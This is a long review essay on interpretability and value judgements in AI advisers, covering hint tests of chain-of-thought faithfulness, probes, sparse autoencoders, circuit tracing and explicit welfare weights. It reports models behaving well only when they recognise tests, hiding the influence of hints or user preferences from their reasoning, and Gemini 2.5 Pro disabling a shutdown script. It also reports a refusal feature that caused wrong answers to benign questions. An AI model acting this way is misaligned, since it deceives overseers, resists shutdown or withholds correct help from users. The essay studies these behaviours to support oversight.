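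An auditor could find this bias without opening the model, by counting how often it recommends each drug to similar patients. But she would have to think of comparing those two drugs, and the model would have to behave the same way in her test as it does in use, which it may not. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release. The rate of misbehaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had unexpectedly dropped to 0 per cent, because the model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well when it did. When researchers found the pattern of internal activity that went with recognising a test and subtracted it, the rate rose to about 8 per cent.

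This counts against London's case for relying on test results. The objection is stronger for written safety tests than for clinical trials, because trials involve real patients whose cases need not look like tests.

### Planting a hint

Researchers usually test a model's stated reasons by adding a hint to a question. They ask the question without the hint, then ask it again with a hint such as "I think the answer is C." If the answer changes to C, the hint probably caused the change. A faithful chain of thought, the reasoning text that a language model writes before its answer, should then mention the hint.

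*CRoS* (2026) describes a careful version. The hint always points to a wrong answer, and the researchers use only questions that the model gets right without it, so a switch is unlikely to be an ordinary mistake. The questions are open-ended, which makes it hard to hit on the hinted answer by luck. A second model reads the reasoning and judges whether it acknowledges the hint's influence. The score is

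switched answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint ÷ all switched answers.

If 80 of 200 answers switch and the reasoning acknowledges the hint in 20 of those 80, the score is 25 per cent. The 120 answers that stayed the same don't count.

A model can also mention a hint without acknowledging its influence. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) therefore uses separate labels for reasoning that only refers to the hint and reasoning in which at least one step depends on it. Suppose a doctor tells a model that she suspects pneumonia. If the reasoning notes her suspicion and then argues for pneumonia from the X-ray alone, she will think she has an independent second opinion, even if her remark determined the answer.

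Turpin, Michael and colleagues showed in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023) that models gave answers influenced by a hint and justified them without mentioning it. Developers have since trained reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. According to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), these are more faithful than other models but still far from perfect. It cites hint tests that Chen, Benton and colleagues ran on reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), and reports that the models' reasoning acknowledged relying on the hint in less than 20 per cent of cases.

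### Preferences in the inbox

An AI adviser that can open a user's email or notes may pick up hints that nobody typed into the question. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 15 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The scenarios included a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees. Each prompt also contained a sign of what the user preferred, for instance that she was liberal or conservative. The sign appeared either in the user's message or in something the model had retrieved with a tool, and it was either a plain summary of the preference or raw material, such as an email thread, from which the model had to infer it.

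The researchers then checked whether the answer took the user's side and whether the reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer to her. The share of all answers that took her side without such a record is

*f* × (1 − *v*),

where *f* is the share of answers that took her side and *v* is the share of those whose reasoning recorded the decision. If half of the answers take her side and the reasoning records the decision in 30 per cent of those, then 35 per cent of all answers side with her silently.

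All 15 models recorded the decision less often when the preference came through a tool than when it was in the message. The gap was 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 and 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. All 15 also recorded it less often when they had to infer the preference from raw material. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed the gap between tool and message by at most 7 points. Asking them to attribute relevant information to its source narrowed the gap for seven models, but Qwen 3.5's gap narrowed mostly because it silently agreed more often when the preference was in the message.

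The absolute rates are less certain. A second AI judge found more recorded decisions than the first did for every model. Each preference also had only two sides, so some answers must have matched the user's side by coincidence, leaving nothing for the reasoning to disclose. The researchers reduced this problem by excluding questions on which the model took a firm position when it had no sign of the user's preference. Some coincidences probably remain, and they may account for part of the gap if an email influences the answer less than a direct message does.

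The result is still a warning for an official whose AI adviser can read her inbox. She may take the advice as support for her plan when the model has simply found out what she wants. Monitoring software might miss this too. Gema and colleagues gave the transcripts to two AI monitors. In the conditions where silent agreement was more common, both were worse at detecting whether a model had recorded its decision. Seeing the reasoning detectably helped the newer monitor only when the preference was in the user's message.

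### Reasoning that a model cannot do without

A model can follow a hint without writing anything down, so hint tests may make its written reasoning look less faithful than it is on harder tasks. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two 2025 studies, by Emmons and colleagues and by Von Arx, which found that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task. If an AI adviser can only work out how nine drugs interact by writing out the steps, a pharmacist who reads those steps is reading the actual calculation.

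By the same logic, written reasoning should be least informative when the model can answer easily. People find it hard to decide whether to leave a partner or accept a refugee family, but a model can produce a fluent answer without any intermediate steps. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* also cites a finding by Boppana and colleagues (2026) that models often keep writing reasoning long after their answer is fixed.

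Newer models need written reasoning less. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI also reports that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If this continues, the pharmacist can rely on the written steps for fewer problems.

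Faithful reasoning is of no use to a reader who can't judge whether it is correct. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, had a model look for security flaws in computer code. Three OpenAI models then voted on whether each analysis was correct, partially correct or incorrect. These graders had the code, the reasoning, the final answer and the reference answer, yet their vote matched the human grade in only 42 per cent of 59 cases. Grading every analysis "correct" would have matched in 53 per cent. The graders assessed analyses from three models in total, and marked only 4 of the 34 incorrect ones as incorrect.

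In one of those cases, the model reported that null characters in a piece of text would make a program underestimate the text's length and then copy too much of it. That cannot happen, because the function that measures the text and the functions that copy it all stop at the same null character. The jury accepted the analysis unanimously.

Li and colleagues also point out that users often don't see the model's original reasoning. A company may instead show a summary or an explanation written for the user, and either can leave out uncertainty and revisions in the original. A doctor reading such a summary has weaker evidence than the researchers had in any of these experiments.

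### Asking a model how it weighs things

Hint tests show whether a model mentions what influenced it without being asked. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, tested whether a model can report its influences when asked. They first gave two OpenAI models from 2024, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, preferences that no one could guess.

The researchers invented 100 characters, each of whom always made one type of choice. "Macbeth", for example, chose between flats that differed in five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height. Each attribute had a random weight from −100 to +100, and Macbeth preferred the flat with the higher score:

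score = *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + *w*₃*a*₃ + *w*₄*a*₄ + *w*₅*a*₅

where each *a* is the value of an attribute and each *w* is its weight. Because the weights were random, Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. The models trained on 50 choices by each character and never saw the weights.

The researchers then had the models make 50 new choices for each character and used these to work out which weights the models were actually using. They asked the models to state the weights in separate conversations, so the models couldn't infer the answer from their earlier choices. Next, they trained the models on correct reports for half of the characters and tested them on the other half. Finally, they tested the models on 100 new characters without training them on those characters' preferences, so the models relied on their own assumptions about, for example, what Jean Valjean would want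 in a cereal.

The table shows how closely the stated weights matched the weights in use. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match, and 0 would mean no relation.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original models, guessing at the trained preferences | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Trained preferences, before practice in reporting | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Trained preferences, after practice | 0.74 | 0.75 |
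| Untrained preferences, before practice | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Untrained preferences, after practice | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The models could therefore report true things about themselves that they could not have inferred from common sense. Practice improved their reports, even about preferences the researchers had not instilled. The best result Plunkett and colleagues know of for people reporting their own weights is about 0.80.

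A correlation of 0.74 means that the stated weights account for about 55 per cent of the variation in the actual weights (0.74²), compared with 29 per cent before practice. Someone who asks an adviser how much it weighed cost against survival might get a useful rough answer, but any single weight could be far from the actual one. Plunkett and colleagues don't know whether the models examined their own workings or whether learning a preference also taught them to describe it. They tested only choices between options with a few measurable attributes, and the models had no reason to hide their preferences.

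An auditor could also get the weights more directly than through self-reports. The researchers estimated them from the models' choices, and an auditor could do the same with a real adviser by giving it a few hundred made-up cases. Whether the weights are the right ones is a question about values, which a later section discusses. Self-reports would add most where nobody can measure the influences from outside, but nobody could check the reports that way in those cases either.

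### Probes

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and transforms them through a series of layers to produce the next word. A probe is a simple classifier that uses those numbers to predict whether an example has some property. Researchers train it on activations recorded from examples with and without that property.

Li and colleagues trained probes to detect whether a model's security analysis had identified a flaw, traced the flow of data or assessed how an attacker could exploit the flaw. The probes achieved AUCs between 0.84 and 0.98. However, the researchers recorded the activations while the model was processing text that included the analysis, and a classifier given only that text did about as well. The probes may have detected only the content of the text, not how the model reached its verdict.

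A probe defines a direction in the activations that runs from "no flaw identified" to "flaw identified". To test whether the model used this information, the researchers fixed the activations at their average value along that direction and had the model write its analysis again. The verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they did the same along random directions. This is some evidence that the model used the information, but it is statistically borderline (p = 0.051).

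A hospital's auditor could use a probe to check whether an AI adviser internally classifies a patient as, say, an alcoholic when its written reasons never mention alcohol. She would then have to intervene on the model's internal activations, as Li and colleagues did, to learn whether the classification affected the advice. A probe can detect only what someone thought to look for and had labelled examples of, so it is a poor way to discover an unexpected aim.

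### Sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders need no labelled examples. Researchers developed them because single neurons often seemed to have unrelated jobs. In a famous case, one neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns a large dictionary of patterns, called features, and rewrites each list of activations *x* as a sum of a few of them:

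*x* ≈ *b* + *s*₁*d*₁ + *s*₂*d*₂ + …

Here *b* is a constant, each *d* is a feature and each *s* is its strength, which is zero for nearly all features at any one time. Training keeps the approximation close and penalises the use of many features, as CORELS penalises each extra rule. People or other models then label a feature based on the texts that activate it most.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) used features from a crosscoder, a close relative of the sparse autoencoder, to explain why a model gave wrong answers to questions it could answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older model, answered all 129 two-option questions correctly. When the researchers added a sentence suggesting that the user would do something harmful with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1 per cent because the model picked the wrong option instead of refusing. Features that detected harm interacted with a feature linked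 to refusal, and together they drew the model's attention away from the correct option. When the researchers turned down the refusal feature alone, accuracy recovered to 93 per cent.

This kind of error is disturbing for a decision-maker. A nurse who asks which dose would be lethal so that she can avoid it might get a wrong answer because her question resembles a poisoner's. The researchers used features to find a cause of the errors that they could confirm by removing it, but they already knew that the answers were wrong. Nobody has shown that a similar search would reliably find such errors in ordinary medical advice.

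Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and were disappointed. They had expected classifiers built on features to handle unfamiliar data better than ordinary probes, but this was mostly false. They now think that anyone who knows what to look for should collect examples of it and study those directly. They still value sparse autoencoders for finding things that nobody was looking for, such as a hidden goal that researchers had deliberately trained into a model. An auditor would need that ability in the case of the two blood-pressure drugs, although a planted goal may be easier to find than one that arose by accident.

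### Circuit tracing

A feature can be active without affecting the answer. Circuit tracing follows how features influence one another from layer to layer and eventually affect the output. Anthropic's May *Circuits Updates* (2026) gives a small example, which the company presents as preliminary. Asked for the colour of grass in one word, a Claude model answered "Green". Two of the active features looked almost the same. Both responded to the word "green" and to passages about it, and both made green-related words more likely.

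When the researchers suppressed one of the two features, the answer changed to "Red", but suppressing the other made no difference. This was because the first feature led to others about naming colours, including one for saying "green", while the second led to features for the numerical codes that web pages use for colours. To test this account, the researchers asked the model for the code for green instead. Suppressing the second feature now changed the answer from the code for green to the code for blue.

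Labels like these could easily mislead an auditor. The researchers assembled ten groups of three to five similar-looking features and asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features in each group. In each group, only one feature changed the model's behaviour on a given prompt. Always ranking that feature first would score 0, and guessing would score 0.5. Claude scored 0.457 using the texts that activated each feature most, and 0.355 using all the information, including the connections. If an auditor finds a feature labelled "patient's race" active while an AI adviser recommends a treatment, she has grounds for suspicion, but she still has to suppress the feature and see whether the recommendation changes.

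Circuit tracing could in principle show a doctor's representative how a recommendation came about, which no other method here attempts. But the grass example has a one-word answer, while treatment advice weighs many facts over several paragraphs. There may also be no compact circuit to find. Li and colleagues ran seven internal analyses to find out why models changed their answers after a hint from an authority. None isolated a compact mechanism, though they note that this doesn't prove there isn't one. Their study is the nearest test of whether internal methods could tell a doctor if her own remark swayed the adviser, which she would want to know.

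### Turning activations into sentences

The newest tools produce output that is easier to read. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced the natural language autoencoder in May. It consists of two language models. The first describes a list of activations in words, and the second tries to reconstruct the activations from the description. Training rewards both for an accurate reconstruction. Anthropic used the method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases in which the model had recognised that it was being tested but had not written this. The Jacobian lens instead lists concepts that a model represents partway through its computation. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) for October describes an improved version.

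Descriptions in sentences would suit a hospital far better than lists of features. But a language model writes these descriptions, and the training doesn't directly reward them for being true, so the original problem partly returns. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a forum post, objects that the describing model can invent the thoughts people want to monitor, and that nobody can trace which part of the activations led to a description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues confirmed their findings about Claude with independent methods. For now, it seems right to treat such descriptions as leads to be checked in this way.

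### Full understanding or useful tools

Many researchers originally hoped to reverse-engineer neural networks almost completely. This goal is attractive for AI advisers because partial tools can find a hidden aim, but only a nearly complete understanding would let an auditor rule one out.

In December 2025, Nanda and colleagues announced that their team had spent the previous year moving away from this goal, which still seemed far out of reach. In their "pragmatic" approach, researchers choose a problem that matters for safety, find a measurable task that stands in for it, and try the simplest methods first. The team regrets having judged sparse autoencoders by how accurately they reconstructed activations, because nobody knew how accurate the reconstructions needed to be.

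Researchers didn't need internal methods to investigate one example of apparent self-preservation. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems on a computer that was due to shut down before the model had finished, and it sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when told to allow the shutdown. Its written reasoning suggested that it was confused by two instructions it couldn't both obey. When the researchers made clear that shutdown took absolute precedence, the model always complied.

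One commenter on the post replied that the most important scientific breakthroughs come from open-ended curiosity and could never have passed such tests of usefulness in advance. The commenter added that much of the field seems to have given up on solving the problem. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that when researchers pursue both understanding and measurable results, they end up prioritizing the results. Nanda and colleagues accept that undirected research may produce the biggest discoveries and that some researchers should pursue it, but they think too many already do, because they enjoy it.

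Researchers who think the ambitious goal is closer than it looked pose a stronger challenge. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that the field misread its early evidence that individual neurons mix unrelated jobs. A 2023 project he started at OpenAI found only about 1.7 per cent of a language model's neurons interpretable, even by the most generous measure. For Qwen3-32B, a more recent model, he tentatively estimates that a neuron pushing in a given direction has one main job in roughly 90 per cent of cases and two related jobs in another 7 per cent. He calls this a working hypothesis and says the figures depend on what counts as one job.

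*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) gives this view some support. Single neurons in open-weight models helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that further training had added. They also detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. But even if nearly every neuron has a clear function, an auditor would still need to know how thousands of them combine to produce one recommendation.

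By late 2026 the pragmatic approach had also gained support at Anthropic. Lindsey wrote on 3 December that the company's interpretability team, which had long aimed at full understanding, had shifted towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One of his reasons is that models' written reasoning is becoming less informative. This somewhat weakens the lesson of the shutdown example, because reading the reasoning is the easiest method but may be the first to stop working.

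In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) treat the pragmatic and ambitious approaches as two of six research directions. They want to combine internal evidence with tests of behaviour, and list false confidence from partial understanding as one of the risks.

### Who would do the examining

A doctor or a minister can't read a model's circuits and has no time to learn. Auditors could use these methods on their behalf, as an engineer inspects a lift for the people who ride in it. An auditor needs access to the model's activations, which anyone can get for an open-weight model but only the developer can grant for a closed one. Anthropic's own staff carried out the examinations of Claude described above, so a hospital that relied on those examinations would be trusting the company that sells the model.

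Auditors would also have to report their findings in a form a hospital can use. Li and colleagues propose that every claim about a model's reasoning come with a statement of what the examiners had access to, which links the claim depends on, and whether evidence supports each link or the examiners assumed it. Part of such a statement for the blood-pressure adviser, with invented results, might look like this.

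| Claim: the adviser does not favour a drug because of who makes it | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The recommendation stays the same when the maker changes | Supported | Same drug recommended in 1,970 of 2,000 paired cases |
| The model did not behave differently because it recognised a test | Supported | Same result after suppressing the internal pattern for recognising tests |
| The test cases resemble this hospital's patients | Assumed | None |

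A hospital manager can follow this without knowing what an activation is. She can see that the claim holds only if her patients resemble the test cases, and she can judge that better than the auditor can. The table gives her no grounds for believing the adviser's written reasons, which need separate evidence. She will need a new statement when the developer replaces the model.

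## The view that value judgements must be open and set by those affected

Supporters of this view want the value judgements in an AI adviser's recommendations to be visible, and they want the people who live with the results to make those judgements. A recommendation depends on what someone wants as well as on the facts, so it could be wrong for the people it serves even if an auditor confirmed that the adviser's reasons were true and had really produced it.

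Value judgements are easy to miss because they usually look like technical settings. Somebody has to choose what the system predicts, how high a risk must be before it recommends action, whose gains and losses count, and how to add them up. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) argues that choosing criteria for allocating resources is a judgement about justice, so organisations should disclose the criteria as far as possible and let those affected object.

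### Predicting costs or predicting illness

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined software that US health systems used to choose patients for a programme of extra care. The software predicted how much each patient would cost. Patients above the 97th percentile qualified automatically, and doctors were asked to consider anyone above the 55th.

Cost understates Black patients' need because the US spends less on them than on equally ill White patients, partly because Black patients have less access to care. At the automatic cut-off, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same help.

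The researchers then trained three new models on the same records, changing only what each one predicted. The table describes the patients at or above the 97th percentile of each model's scores.

| What the model predicts | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
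| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each of the three models is the best at finding what it was trained to find, so an accuracy test can't show which one to use. A hospital that mainly wants to control spending has reason to choose the first, and one that wants to reach the sickest patients has reason to choose the third.

Leaving the final decision to doctors barely helped. Black patients made up 19.2 per cent of those the doctors enrolled, and would have made up 18.3 per cent if the doctors had picked at random among patients with similar scores. Changing the software's target helped much more. When the researchers and the manufacturer tried a target that combined health with cost, the excess illness among Black patients, compared with White patients with the same score, fell by 84 per cent.

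*Disciplining Deliberation* (Fazelpour, 2024) argues that people too readily treat a trade-off between two properties of a model, such as accuracy and fairness, as a conflict between the values themselves. The hospital software supports this argument, because giving up some accuracy in predicting costs made the model better at finding sick patients and fairer to Black patients.

### Where the line for action falls

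A forecast of a 15 per cent risk doesn't recommend anything until someone decides how much risk is too much. Suppose a doctor has to decide whether to treat a patient who may or may not have an illness. Let *p* be the chance that he has it, *M* the cost of missing it and *N* the cost of treating him needlessly. If she treats, the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *N*. If she doesn't, it is *p* × *M*. Treatment is the better choice when *p* × *M* is larger than (1 − *p*) × *N*, which happens when *p* is above the threshold

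*t* = *N* / (*N* + *M*).

If missing the illness is 9 times as bad as needless treatment, a patient should be treated when the risk of illness is above 1/(1 + 9), or 10 per cent. If it is 3 times as bad, the threshold is 25 per cent. A patient with a 15 per cent risk should be treated in the first case but not in the second, although the forecast is the same. When an AI adviser only recommends "treat", its recommendation depends on a ratio that the patient did not choose.

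The formula comes from Pauker and Kassirer, and it suits a patient who may already be ill. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, show that it goes wrong when doctors define the illness by the very event they want to prevent, such as a second blood clot. The threshold for the risk of that event is then

*v* × *h* / *r*,

where *h* is the chance that the treatment causes serious harm, *r* is the share of events it prevents, and *v* is how bad the patient considers the harm compared with the event. If a drug prevents 10 per cent of heart attacks and has a 1 per cent risk of a serious side effect, someone who thinks the two equally bad should take it above a 10 per cent risk. Someone who thinks the side effect twice as bad should wait until the risk is 20 per cent.

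Patients' preferences do differ in this way. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, describe two men who might need a biopsy for prostate cancer. One has school-age children and badly wants to catch any dangerous cancer early, while the other dislikes invasive procedures. The risk at which each man would accept a biopsy should differ, but only within limits. The researchers would consider it unreasonable to demand a risk above 20 per cent, which means counting a missed cancer as less than four times as bad as a needless biopsy. That limit is also a value judgement, though probably one that most patients would share.

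A developer can avoid choosing a threshold for the patient by showing the consequences of different ones. *A Parsimonious Machine Learning Model for Predicting Invasive Coronary Angiography Referral*, a study of heart patients, reports the consequences per 1,000 patients at thresholds of 5, 10, 15, 20 and 30 per cent.

Many systems have a threshold that nobody consciously chose. A program that labels people "high risk" when their chance of reoffending is above 50 per cent treats false alarms and missed reoffenders as equally bad. *Improving Fairness in Criminal Justice Algorithmic Risk Assessments Using Conformal Prediction Sets* (2020) warns that if stakeholders don't set the relative weights of such errors, the algorithm will in effect set them, possibly in a way that defies common sense.

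### The number in Philadelphia

Officials in Philadelphia did choose how to weigh the errors. According to the National Institute of Justice's *Predicting Recidivism Risk* (2013), the city's probation department worked with criminologists on a tool that sorted people on probation into high, moderate and low risk, with closer supervision for those at high risk. The criminologists told the officials that they had to specify how much worse one error was than the other, because the tool required a figure. The officials decided that mistaking a future serious offender for a lower-risk person was 2.6 times as bad as supervising someone intensively without need. With only two categories, that ratio would put the threshold at about 28 per cent (1/3.6).

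They also decided that a "serious" crime meant murder, attempted murder, aggravated assault, rape or arson, and that about 15 per cent of people should count as high risk. The 15 per cent figure came from weeks of studying caseloads and staffing, so the label "high risk" partly reflected how many officers the city could afford.

One of the criminologists, Geoffrey Barnes, said that the agency's leaders had to set the balance because they "live with the consequences of any error". That is a good reason not to leave the choice to statisticians, but people on probation and victims of crime live with those consequences at least as much. *Machine Learning Fairness in Justice Systems* (2020) notes that justice agencies sometimes have an incentive to intervene too much, because the burdens of needless interventions are small and spread across many individuals, while one missed offender can do great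 harm that the whole community feels. An official who sets the ratio alone may set it too high for the same reason.

### Adding up the effects on several people

When a decision affects several people, someone also has to weigh their interests against one another. Economists do this with a social welfare function, a rule that combines everyone's wellbeing into one ranking of outcomes. Suppose a council can adopt plan A or plan B, and three residents' wellbeing under each plan is as follows.

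| | Three residents' wellbeing | Sum | Sum of square roots | Worst-off person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 9, 9, 1 | **19** | 7 | 1 |
| Plan B | 6, 6, 5 | 17 | **7.14** | **5** |

A utilitarian function adds up wellbeing and ranks A higher. A Rawlsian function counts only the worst-off person's wellbeing and ranks B higher. The sum of square roots also ranks B higher, because it gives more weight to gains for people who have little. Raising someone from 1 to 2 adds 0.41, while raising someone from 8 to 9 adds 0.17. But the two plans' totals are close. If the two better-off residents had 9.5 each under plan A, the sum of square roots would rank A higher, while the Rawlsian function would still rank B higher.

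An adviser that recommends plan A could therefore be right about all of the plan's effects and still give advice that the third resident has good reason to reject. To object, she needs to know which rule the adviser used. She may also want to ask how anyone measured her wellbeing as 1 and her neighbours' as 9 on the same scale.

A planner can also combine rules. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) describes a method for working out how the rules developers use to align an AI system affect people's welfare, and for finding rules that would produce the desired effects. The method can maximise total welfare while limiting the harm to any individual or group. If the council required that nobody fall below 3, for example, only plan B would qualify. The paper applies its rules to real people's preferences about allocating kidneys and distributing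 donated food. The method assumes that each person's welfare is a weighted sum of a fixed list of features, which is more plausible for food deliveries than for advice about a marriage.

### A pandemic adviser with explicit weights

Trott, Srinivasa and colleagues (2021), in *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design*, built an early adviser whose weights anyone could see and change. They used the AI Economist, a system for designing policy in simulations, to look for better US responses to Covid-19. In the simulation, the governments of the 50 states and Washington, D.C. each chose how strict their restrictions would be, and the federal government chose how much to pay residents, up to $55 per person per day. Each government learned by trial and error to maximise

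welfare = *α* × health + (1 − *α*) × economy,

where *α* is the weight on health. The health score fell with every death and the economic score rose with output. Having no restrictions scored 0 for health and 1 for the economy, and the strictest restrictions scored the reverse.

The researchers had to estimate *α* because no government had published one. For each government, they simulated its actual policy, no restrictions and the strictest restrictions. They drew a curve of the form economy = (1 − health)^*x* through the three results to represent the best combinations available. Then they found the *α* that made the actual result the best point on the curve.

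Suppose a state's actual policy scored 0.5 for health and 0.75 for the economy. The curve through that point has *x* ≈ 0.415, and gaining one more unit of health there means losing about 0.62 units of economy. The state's choice is the best one only if it values a unit of health at 0.62 times a unit of economy, which gives *α* ≈ 0.38. This weight depends on how the researchers scaled the two scores, so it doesn't show that the state cared more about money than lives. The method also assumes that governments got what they wanted. If a governor reopened too early by mistake, the estimate would reflect that mistake rather than the state's preference.

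In the simulation, the AI policies based on these weights raised federal welfare by 4.7 per cent compared with the real policies, and raised welfare in 33 of the 51 jurisdictions. They imposed stricter rules early and relaxed them sooner. Fewer people died, but average unemployment was higher, so someone who gave jobs more than the estimated weight might have preferred the real policies.

The AI policies spent an average of $35 billion on payments to residents, compared with $630 billion in reality. When the researchers quadrupled the federal government's weight on health relative to the economy, spending rose to $4.4 trillion, because payments made it easier for states to accept strict rules. An official who saw only the recommended amount would not have known how much it depended on that weight.

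Whether a payment scores well also depends on whose outcomes are counted. In the simulation, an extra dollar always improved a state's economic score, because the state received the money, and always worsened the federal score, because the federal government had to borrow it. An adviser to a governor and an adviser to the president could therefore disagree even if they used the same data and the same *α*.

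The researchers chose a simple model for the AI's decisions, with coefficients that people could read. The coefficients showed, for example, that the policies relaxed restrictions as time passed, which the researchers thought might be a worse reason than the state of the epidemic. But the coefficients don't show *α*, so someone could follow every step from infections to restrictions without learning how the designers had valued a death.

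A simulation like this cannot show that the advice would have worked. It treated everyone within a state as equally affected and assumed that infections never crossed state lines. It also used data from all of 2020 to design policies starting in March of that year. On 2021 data, it explained 54 per cent of the variation in unemployment and only 35 per cent of the variation in deaths. Trott and colleagues said they did not endorse using the policies, and that real users should specify their priorities first, with input from representative stakeholders, instead of inferring them from past decisions.

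### Whose goals should the advice serve?

Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, distinguish direct from social alignment. An AI system is directly aligned if it pursues its operator's goals, even when this harms others. It is socially aligned if it pursues the broader goals of society, taking into account everyone it affects. In one of their examples, a developer builds a recommendation system to keep people engaged on a social network. The system keeps them engaged but also makes politics much more polarised, and the developer changes nothing. The system is directly aligned but not socially aligned.

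The operator of an AI adviser is often a company or a hospital, whose goals may differ from those of the person asking for advice. Some people want the adviser to be directly aligned with the user instead of the operator. Others would give priority to society, a professional's duty to a client, or rules that people have agreed on through fair deliberation.

A woman with a mild chest infection might ask an adviser whether to take an antibiotic before a long trip. The drug would slightly reduce her risk of getting worse while she is away, but it would also slightly increase the spread of resistant bacteria, which could harm patients she will never meet.

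If the adviser serves her goals, it will probably recommend the antibiotic. The best argument for serving her goals is that she knows what the trip means to her and how much illness would bother her. *Ethics and governance of trustworthy medical artificial intelligence* warns against a "computer knows best" model of medicine, in which an algorithm recommends whatever maximises life expectancy to a patient who would rather minimise pain. But that patient's choice affects mainly the patient, whereas the antibiotic also puts other people at risk.

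Social alignment would count those people, who are not otherwise represented in the conversation. But it is hard to find out what society wants. Suppose three people rank three policies. One prefers A to B to C, another B to C to A, and the third C to A to B. Two of the three then prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so no policy comes first. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no method of combining preferences avoids all such problems unless one person dictates the result. Korinek and Balwit therefore propose that AI systems follow only the rankings on which nearly everyone agrees. Nearly everyone would agree that people shouldn't take antibiotics for no reason, but they probably wouldn't agree on how much risk this woman should accept for the sake of strangers.

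A professional has a special duty to her client. A doctor who accepts that duty might prescribe an antibiotic if it is likely to help her patient, even if a planner concerned with resistance would not. The duty is well justified, since patients and defendants speak more openly to someone who is on their side. But a doctor with two patients and one ventilator owes her best efforts to both, so she needs another rule to choose between them. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* lists considerations that people weigh when ventilators are scarce, including the chance of survival, age, dependants, past injustice and responsibility for the illness.

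Fair deliberation could supply the rule. A panel of patients, doctors and members of the public might agree on how serious an infection must be to justify an antibiotic. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) describes accounts of this kind, in which people who disagree about values can still agree on a procedure. *Justice After Identity* (2026) likewise treats alignment as the problem of deciding which values should govern people who disagree. This approach is attractive because someone who loses under the rule may still accept that it was fair. However, the panel might adopt a rule that denies this woman a drug she badly wants, and whoever selects its members has a lot of influence over the outcome.

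Who should set the threshold depends on who bears the consequences. If they fall almost entirely on the user, as with a biopsy, she should set it, and a panel that overrode her would benefit nobody. If they fall mainly on others, she shouldn't set it alone. The antibiotic case is in between, so a panel could decide how much weight resistance deserves, and the woman could decide how much she minds being ill on her trip.

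Publishing a list of principles would not be enough to make such choices open. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) found that people who rate AI answers differ in which principles they put first when principles conflict. If an adviser's principles include both "respect the patient's wishes" and "protect public health", the woman still can't tell what it will do about her antibiotic unless she knows which one takes priority, or how much weight each one has. Experiments are needed to find out whether language models weigh such principles as the public would.

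### Duties that are not weights

A judge may not detain someone she knows to be innocent, even if doing so would deter a great deal of crime. It seems wrong to explain this by giving the person's freedom a large weight, because enough deterrence could still outweigh it. Korinek and Balwit accept that social welfare functions, as commonly used, can miss duties of this kind. A welfare function could include a penalty for breaking a duty, but it is hard to say how large the penalty should be.

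A better reply is to treat the duty as a limit. The adviser first rules out options that violate someone's rights and then applies its weights to the rest, much as a council could rule out plans that leave anyone below 3. Duties can still conflict, such as keeping a patient's secret and warning someone he has threatened. Disclosure also remains just as important, because the people affected need to know an adviser's limits at least as much as its weights.

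### Goods without a common scale

Many people find it absurd or offensive to put a death and a fall in output on the same scale. Someone choosing between caring for a parent and taking a job abroad may also feel that neither option is better and that the two aren't equally good. If an adviser scores them 71 and 68, the scores are more precise than the comparison allows.

Defenders of explicit weights answer that decisions imply weights even when nobody states them. A doctor who treats a patient at 15 per cent risk acts as if missing the illness were at least 5.7 times as bad as needless treatment (0.85/0.15). But that decision gives only a lower limit, and a doctor who treats one patient at 15 per cent and later refuses to treat another at 20 per cent may have no stable weight at all.

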